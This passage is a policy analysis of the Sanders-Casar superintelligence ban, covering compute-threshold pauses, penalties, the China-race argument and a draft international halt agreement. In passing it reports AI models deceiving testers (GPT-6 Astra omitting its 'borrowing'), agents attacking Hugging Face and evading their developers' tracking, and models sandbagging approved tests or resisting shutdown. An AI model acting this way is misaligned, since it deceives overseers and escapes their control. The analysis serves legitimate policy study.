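| S. 2938, September 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Long autonomous operation, better-than-human performance across domains, and the potential to modify itself to escape control | Part of an Energy Department study |
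| Section 1535, December 2025 | AGI | Not defined | Part of a Pentagon committee's work |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or disempower humanity | A permanent ban |
| Sanders-Casar press release, 23 September 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | AI that exceeds people across "most domains", or can destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban |
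| Executive order, 29 September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" | All AI | The wording of official documents |

The first Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence was almost the same as the definition of AGI in S. 2604, another senator's bill on military use of AGI. The Sanders-Casar definition was slightly looser, since it said "a broad range" where S. 2604 said "most", and a broad range can be less than most. The Sanders-Casar bill would have had the government destroy roughly the same systems that S. 2604 would have had the Pentagon plan to adopt.

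A loose definition is much more serious in a law whose violation can lead to prison than in a study. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the bill's testing program would assess superintelligence, so a bad definition would at worst misdirect researchers. The bill also contains a phrase that would set a higher bar for breadth. In its opening findings, reproduced by Congress.wiki, Congress would recognize that AI is advancing toward human-level ability in "virtually all domains".

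### The precursor characteristics

The ban would also reach AI well below superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reported. These include the ability to do any of the following:

- "Uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to help people design them better than they could without the AI.
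- Deceive humans.
- Modify its own functions.

The 3 September announcement also listed "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous abilities that would make a system illegal. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar stressed that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. In his written statement, he called for an immediate halt to AI that can "develop new AI instead of humans".

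Accounts of the bill differ on what would happen to a system with one of these abilities. Casar called it a ban, while Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. According to the press release, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligence. The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that a company could keep a model with one of these abilities if it removed the ability, but could not keep a superintelligence in any form.

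The items on the list are easier to test for than superintelligence itself, but each needs a threshold. For weapons, testers can compare what people achieve with and without the model, as the 2024 Senate bill S. 5616 would have required. They would then need to decide how much improvement is too much, since even a good search engine helps a little.

Deception is harder to limit by law. A model that can bluff at poker or write a convincing con artist for a novel has the capacity to deceive, so a ban on that capacity would cover nearly every chatbot. A ban on models that deceive their users or developers would make more sense, but current models sometimes do that too. For example, GPT-6 Astra did not mention its borrowing in Epoch AI's test.

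Self-modification has the same problem. An AI agent that writes itself a new tool, or edits its own future instructions, has arguably modified its own functions. Programmers use such agents every day. Lawmakers are presumably more worried about a system that retrains itself or designs its successor without people checking the result.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Sanders and Casar's press release largely supports this. They wrote that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI.

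The sponsors would probably not consider this a flaw, since they think present models are dangerous and want to stop them from becoming more so. The disagreement is over how much a current model's traits show about future models. Helping with biological weapons is dangerous whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, but an agent that edits its own instructions is mostly harmless now. The reason to ban such an agent is a prediction about future models. A more precise bill could prohibit help with biological weapons and require human approval and monitoring for agents that edit their own instructions.

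### The pause on advanced AI

The pause depends on how much computation was used to train a system, not on what the system can do. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines an advanced AI system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold, and the three state laws use one ten times higher.

The process would work roughly like this:

1. The pause on developing advanced systems begins at once.
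2. It ends when the Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, with advice from a board of scientists and other experts.
3. A company that wants to build or sell advanced AI then gets a charter from the department.
4. The company submits a plan before it develops a model.
5. The department gives final approval before the public can use it.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a delay in setting up the department would prolong the pause, whereas delay under the testing bills would let companies keep improving their models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties, for example, would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed the Sanders-Casar bill on 1 July 2027 and the department also took 18 months to set up, the pause would last until 1 January 2029. A White House that disliked the pause would have a strong reason to set up the department quickly, and one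 that wanted a longer pause could hire slowly.

"Fully staffed" is an odd condition, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies. The newest cabinet department, Homeland Security, opened about two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it took over many existing agencies. An AI department would have far less to start from, since CAISI, which tests models now, is small. A deadline or a list of posts to fill would make the end of the pause easier to predict.

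Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI, and *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, concludes that existing chatbots would not automatically become illegal. But companies regularly retrain models already on the market, partly to fix dangerous flaws. The pause would need an exception for that work, or it could leave people using models with known flaws.

### Where the compute line falls

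A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words in the training data. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per active parameter for each token during training. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

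| Hypothetical model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Slightly larger | 56 billion | 30 trillion | 1.008 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Large | 300 billion | 60 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The first two models would be nearly identical, but a company could keep developing only the smaller one. Any numerical limit, including a speed limit, has this effect. The law would therefore need an exact method of counting, because the rule of thumb is not accurate to within 1%. A company could also design a model to finish just under the limit.

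Later training could make the small model stronger. Using an extra 1% of compute for this would bring its total to 9.999 × 10^24 operations, still just under the limit even if the law counts every stage. Based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of the gains from such work, the model might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. At the upper end of that range, it would be better than the large model was at the end of its main run.

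Better algorithms would also make the limit less effective during the pause. At the faster of the two rates in DeepMind's report, a sixfold saving in computation each year, a developer could match the large model with fewer than 10^25 operations after about 16 months, before an 18-month pause ended. At the slower, threefold rate, this would take about 26 months. Progress might slow during a pause, since companies test many of their ideas on large models, but research on small models would remain legal.

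The line misses some other routes to a capable system:

- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. The rule of thumb counts only the small model's own training.
- A model can do better on a hard problem if it spends more computing power on the answer. None of that counts as training.
- A company can run many copies together. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a limit on training compute takes no account of how many a company runs.

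The limit can also cover systems that pose little danger. A large model that only predicts how proteins behave could take more than 10^25 operations to train. Casar has praised AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", so he might support an exception for narrow scientific models. There is also no known revenue test like the one in the state laws. By Heim and Koessler's figures, about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a year would reach the limit. A well-funded startup could manage that, and perhaps a university.

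A compute limit could still be useful for a temporary pause. Inspectors could enforce it from the first day, before anyone had agreed on a test for superintelligence, and it would stop the largest training runs. But it is a poor basis for a permanent rule, and the bill does not use it as one. The bill's ban on superintelligence would also cover a model trained with little compute. However, the department would first have to find out about that model, and a developer below the compute threshold might not have to submit a plan for it.

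### The department and the penalties

The ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, so someone who bought or passed on a copy would also break the law. The Department of Artificial Intelligence, led by a cabinet secretary, would monitor frontier systems from development to use. According to Tom's Guide, it could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

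Supervising the destruction of a superintelligence may be hard. As Barnett points out, nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. If the system could also resist being shut down, officials might reach it too late. Most of the bill's practical value therefore lies in the steps that come before superintelligence, such as the pause, the plans and the precursor tests.

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who act recklessly. A junior programmer following orders would probably not be at risk, though a hobbyist who modified a downloaded model could be.

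Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes a penalty that could be milder: a company loses its authorization to operate and may forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. The difference is large for a company like Google, which under the milder penalty could lose its right to build advanced AI but still sell advertising.

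By comparison, the FRONTIER Act would fine companies up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions of dollars might accept such fines as a business expense, but it could not treat dissolution that way. But prosecutors may hesitate to dissolve a company that employs thousands of people and runs services that hospitals and banks depend on, and the threat would deter companies less if they expected this. The bill would be more credible with smaller penalties for smaller violations.

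Because the penalties are severe, the vague definitions are a legal problem as well as a practical one. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and courts can strike down those that are too vague. A company could argue that developers cannot tell whether a model will exceed human performance in most domains until they have trained it.

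The recklessness requirement is a partial answer. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Suppose a company trains a model under an approved plan, and tests show that it beats professionals in 12 of 20 fields. Its executives would probably not be guilty if they had good reason to expect a weaker model, and if they stopped and called the department. They would be at much greater legal risk if their own staff had predicted the result. But a company could then protect its executives by making fewer forecasts, or by not writing them down, when the government would want it to make more.

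The department could solve much of the remaining problem by publishing a list of domains, a human standard for each and an approved set of tests, so that developers would know roughly what was banned. But this would give officials a great deal of power to decide what counts as a crime, and a company could train its models to do slightly worse on the approved tests.

### Supporters and critics

The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. The 3 September announcement cites promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office wrote that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, which was harsh but largely fair at the time. Since then, Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its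 next model by at least six weeks, which is far less than the bill would require.

Some people who build AI support the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for his employer, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe".

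Their support shows that some people with direct knowledge of the technology back the ban, but not how many. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,100 signers on its first day, asked only for the tools to slow AI down. Scholz also called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of endorsing a permanent one.

Gary Marcus, who has long accused the AI industry of hype, objects most to the ban's permanence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, and repeats his 2023 call for a federal AI agency. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He wrote on 3 September, before the sponsors released the bill's text, so he was responding to the looser definition. The narrower definition does not resolve his objection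 to permanence.

The bill's ban is "permanent", meaning that it has no expiry date. This is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers would lift a prohibition once the public wanted superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Congress could repeal the ban, but that would need a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, and it could take years after the science had changed. Congress could instead write the statement's two conditions into the bill, along with a procedure for deciding when they hold. The sponsors would give up little by doing this if they believe the conditions are far from being met.

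The Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not say which parts went too far. The group works with both parties, so it also has a practical reason not to endorse a bill by two leading progressives.

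Consumers would notice the pause sooner than the ban. Tom's Guide expects more powerful AI tools to be released more slowly, and patients and businesses would wait longer for them. Sanders has compared the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. If he is right about its scale and likelihood, a delay of a year or two is minor by comparison, but someone who thinks the danger is remote would see the delay as a real loss with very little benefit.

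The bill was still in committee in November and will expire with this Congress. Its sponsors had said it would be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, which they did. But the main Democratic proposals since the election would require testing and licensing of advanced AI but would not ban superintelligence, and even those need Republican votes in the Senate. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would almost certainly veto a ban.

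*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives also see the ban as a top priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates. Sanders said they have "got to start talking about it now". A president elected in 2028 would take office in January 2029, more than a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.

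## Would American limits hand the lead to China?

A law that limits American companies would not stop Chinese ones, so if the United States slows down alone, a rival may build superintelligence first. Americans would then face whatever dangers it brought, with no say in how it was built, and would lose the economic and military advantages of leading. On this view, a ban by one country would not give even its supporters what they want, because another country would build superintelligence anyway.

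President Trump made a version of this argument to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to Roll Call, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would keep it that way. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Common Dreams reports that he expected the technology to be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and refused to stifle it. In the same speech he announced "super intelligence" as his new name for all AI, so he may not have meant machines far more capable than people. The argument is stronger if he did, because a country might never recover from coming second in superintelligence, whereas it would only lose sales by coming second in chatbots.

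The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made this argument about the Sanders-Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, wrote that China would not stop just because the United States did, and that a decisive Chinese lead would harm the American economy and national security "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks" (ITIF, 2026).

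Castro also argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This argument applies regardless of competition with China. A deal with China would resolve his first objection but strengthen this one, because patients in both countries would have to wait for any treatments the research might produce. His phrase "a sweeping ban on future advances" overstates the permanent part of the bill, which covers only superintelligence. It better describes the temporary pause, which would stop new general-purpose models that doctors and scientists might use.

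The argument about China needs four premises:

1. China is trying to build superintelligence.
2. It is close enough behind that an American slowdown would let it get there first.
3. Whoever builds superintelligence can control it.
4. The two countries could not verify an agreement to stop.

### China's aims and the size of the gap

China is plainly competing in advanced AI, and some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was his company's ultimate aim. It is less clear whether the government shares that goal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but expected that this could change. Congress also treats the question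 as open, since section 1535 orders the Pentagon to find out whether adversaries are trying to build AGI.

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that President Xi Jinping has said AI must develop under human control. Xi gives up little by saying so, and Trump suspects an ulterior motive. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading," he told reporters in September. A country that is behind gains if the country in the lead slows down, but it may also worry about losing control of the technology.

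Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary by a factor of four. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says the lead is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and adds that some people say two. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

Even a six-month lead can matter a great deal when AI is improving fast. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months. At that rate, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2.3 times as capable in cybersecurity, and a two-year lead about 28 times. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If a Chinese company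 had built such a model first, the United States might have learned of those weaknesses from an attack.

The table shows how much a halt would reduce the American lead under each estimate. It assumes that American progress stops completely and Chinese progress continues at its usual speed.

| American lead today | After a 3-month halt | After a 6-month halt | After an 18-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
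| 6 months | 3 months ahead | Level | 12 months behind |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| 24 months | 21 months ahead | 18 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

Dario Amodei's proposed wait of up to three months between models would reduce the American lead by less than the table suggests, because researchers could keep working with older models. But there would be a wait with every new model, so the losses could add up. The Sanders-Casar pause could easily last 18 months, which would give China the lead on most of these estimates.

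Trump's claim that the United States is a year or two ahead weakens his case against short delays. If he is right, the country could spend three months checking whether a model is safe and still be ahead. The objection to even a brief slowdown depends on the lead being small, and some of the evidence that it is small comes from researchers who want an agreement to halt development.

### Would the winner stay in control?

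The claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" is true only if the winner can control what it has built. Miotti argues that superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives, and that no country could use them as it uses nuclear weapons. In its *Summary* of the Scher draft, MIRI likewise expects catastrophe whichever country wins.

The summer's cyberattacks are some evidence for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all lost track of what their models were doing, and those models were far weaker than a superintelligence. But nobody's AI escaped for good, and control methods may improve along with the models. Some developers hope to have AI do much of the research on making its successors safe. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AI able to do this research may itself be unsafe, and that the companies had published no detailed plan for using AI this way.

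Doubts that superintelligence can be controlled do not justify one country slowing down alone, though, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first if it races, but only 30% if it slows down alone. A hurried builder is more likely to lose control than a careful one, and in this example China hurries whether or not the United States slows down.

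| Chance that the builder loses control | American choice | US builds and controls it | China builds and controls it | Nobody controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in a hurry, 10% with care | Race | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 20% in a hurry, 10% with care | Slow down alone | 27% | 56% | 17% |
| 80% in a hurry, 60% with care | Race | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| 80% in a hurry, 60% with care | Slow down alone | 12% | 14% | 74% |

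If superintelligence is fairly easy to control, slowing down alone lowers the United States' chance of success by 37 percentage points and the chance of disaster by only 3, which supports Castro's objection. If it is very hard to control, racing is a very bad choice, but slowing down alone still leaves a 74% chance of disaster because China keeps going. So someone who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence has a strong reason to want both countries to stop, but a much weaker reason to want the United States to stop alone.

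### A draft agreement to stop together

Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote their draft so that countries would halt together. They accept that the United States cannot usefully stop alone, and they think an agreement between only the United States and China would also fail, probably within a couple of years, as another country caught up. Their plan starts with those two countries, which would form an executive council, and then brings in as many others as possible. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and reluctant countries could face sanctions.

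The first set of rules limits training compute:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

These limits are very strict. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause and a hundredth of the one in the state laws. About 100 Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a year would reach it, by Heim and Koessler's figures. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would forbid training a new model on that scale, while the Sanders-Casar pause would not. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

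Inspectors could enforce the limits only if they knew where the chips were. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work. They would have to find existing chips because even a tiny share of the world's total, if hidden, could be enough to train a dangerous model.

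Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 16 running at full speed would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22. The owner of a small cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily but would have difficulty building a frontier model.

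Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking, which would allow fewer inspections.

The third part, restrictions on research, is the most controversial, and even the plan's proponents say they dislike it. They think the plan fails without it because better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on compute. If algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the proponents consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

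A sudden breakthrough during a halt could also make the limits useless with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

The draft would therefore ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be a sign of secret research. The draft would explicitly exempt self-driving cars and other narrow applications, which partly answers Castro's worry about medical progress.

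If a country broke the rules openly, the others would start with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. That could include sabotage or military force, and the paper compares such measures to past interventions against countries that violated arms control agreements. This threat might be the hardest part to make credible between two nuclear powers. The United States could credibly threaten a small country that had an illegal data center, but threatening China would be far more dangerous.

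Governments could adopt the draft in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter rules as political support grows, an approach arms control negotiators have often used. The halt could last decades. It would end once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and governments could prevent misuse.

### Weaknesses in the draft

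Scher and colleagues admit that neither government wants such an agreement yet. They also admit that it would require giving up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think a few people in control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

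The plan also preserves the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. A country that broke the agreement could use them to start a large training run quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but it would be even harder to win support for the agreement.

Verification is more feasible than the fourth premise suggests. Frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from a few suppliers, and large data centers are hard to hide. Verifying what the chips and the researchers are doing is much harder. Three months before the draft came out, Scher (2025) acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Secret government research would be the hardest case, since a government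 could forbid its scientists to talk.

Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the plan would work if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to police how models are used as well as how they are trained. A year later, Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research under human supervision, so an agreement written today would probably need the more invasive controls on use that they hoped to avoid.

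### What the ban bill would do abroad

The Sanders-Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to keep anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate. Roll Call reports that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

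These provisions only partly answer the objection, because the domestic pause would begin at once, whether or not China had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Congress could partly address their concern by delaying the pause until China accepted matching limits, but that would let China decide when the American pause began.

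Export controls could protect the American lead by denying China chips, but they could make an agreement with China less likely. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If the US government wanted China's help in tracking every AI chip, it would have to explain why it also wanted to keep most of them from China.

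### What Trump and Xi agreed

Members of Congress wanted AI limits on the agenda when Xi visited Washington in late September. Senator Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on inspections and safety standards.

According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House also said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting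 on brakes".

The channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that neither government has a clear way to reassure the other in such a case. A working channel would at least let Washington explain quickly what had happened. But Beijing might not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident.

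The details were still missing two months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident, and suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

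Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for both countries to coordinate on safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

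The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching a system on, and there is no known way to check compliance. The agreement doesn't affect what companies build.

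These talks resemble the confidence-building stage of the Scher draft, but without the transparency measures meant to accompany it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. But in September Trump treated that lead as a reason against openness, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

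Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among their unresolved disputes.

### Preparing without slowing down

The objection is much weaker against laws that prepare for superintelligence without delaying anyone. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose 23 such measures. They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for steps that would be worth taking even if AI never automates its own research. They also required that no measure put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, which comes close to testing each one against the China objection.

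Their proposals include giving the government more insight into automated AI research, building up its expertise and strengthening society's defenses against AI-driven disruption. They also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain time for managing risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A larger lead could give the United States time to work on safety if it had to, which reverses the usual argument that protecting the lead means avoiding limits. But this only works if a future government is willing to use that time for safety instead of treating each gain in the lead as a reason to go faster.

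Section 1535 and the incident reports that state laws require cause almost no delay for American companies, and the FRONTIER Act would cause little outside emergencies. The objection that limits would help China catch up applies at least partly to the MONITOR Act, because companies would have to wait for approval of every covered model. Some kinds of preparation would help the United States stay ahead. Better security at AI companies, for example, would make it harder for China to close the gap by stealing a model.

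Preparation may not be enough. An incident report does not stop a dangerous training run, and a government that has prepared to slow AI still has to decide to do it. It would then face the same objection, that limits would hand the lead to China, and by then an agreement may be harder to verify.

The best way to prepare for that decision may be to develop the technology for verifying an agreement. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up this work so that countries that distrust each other can still make deals. American researchers could build and test chip monitors in American data centers without China's cooperation or a pause in training. If China then refused to sign, the United States would have spent some research money but given up none of its lead. If a frightening incident made both governments want to stop, they would not have to spend the first year or two inventing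 a way to check on each other.
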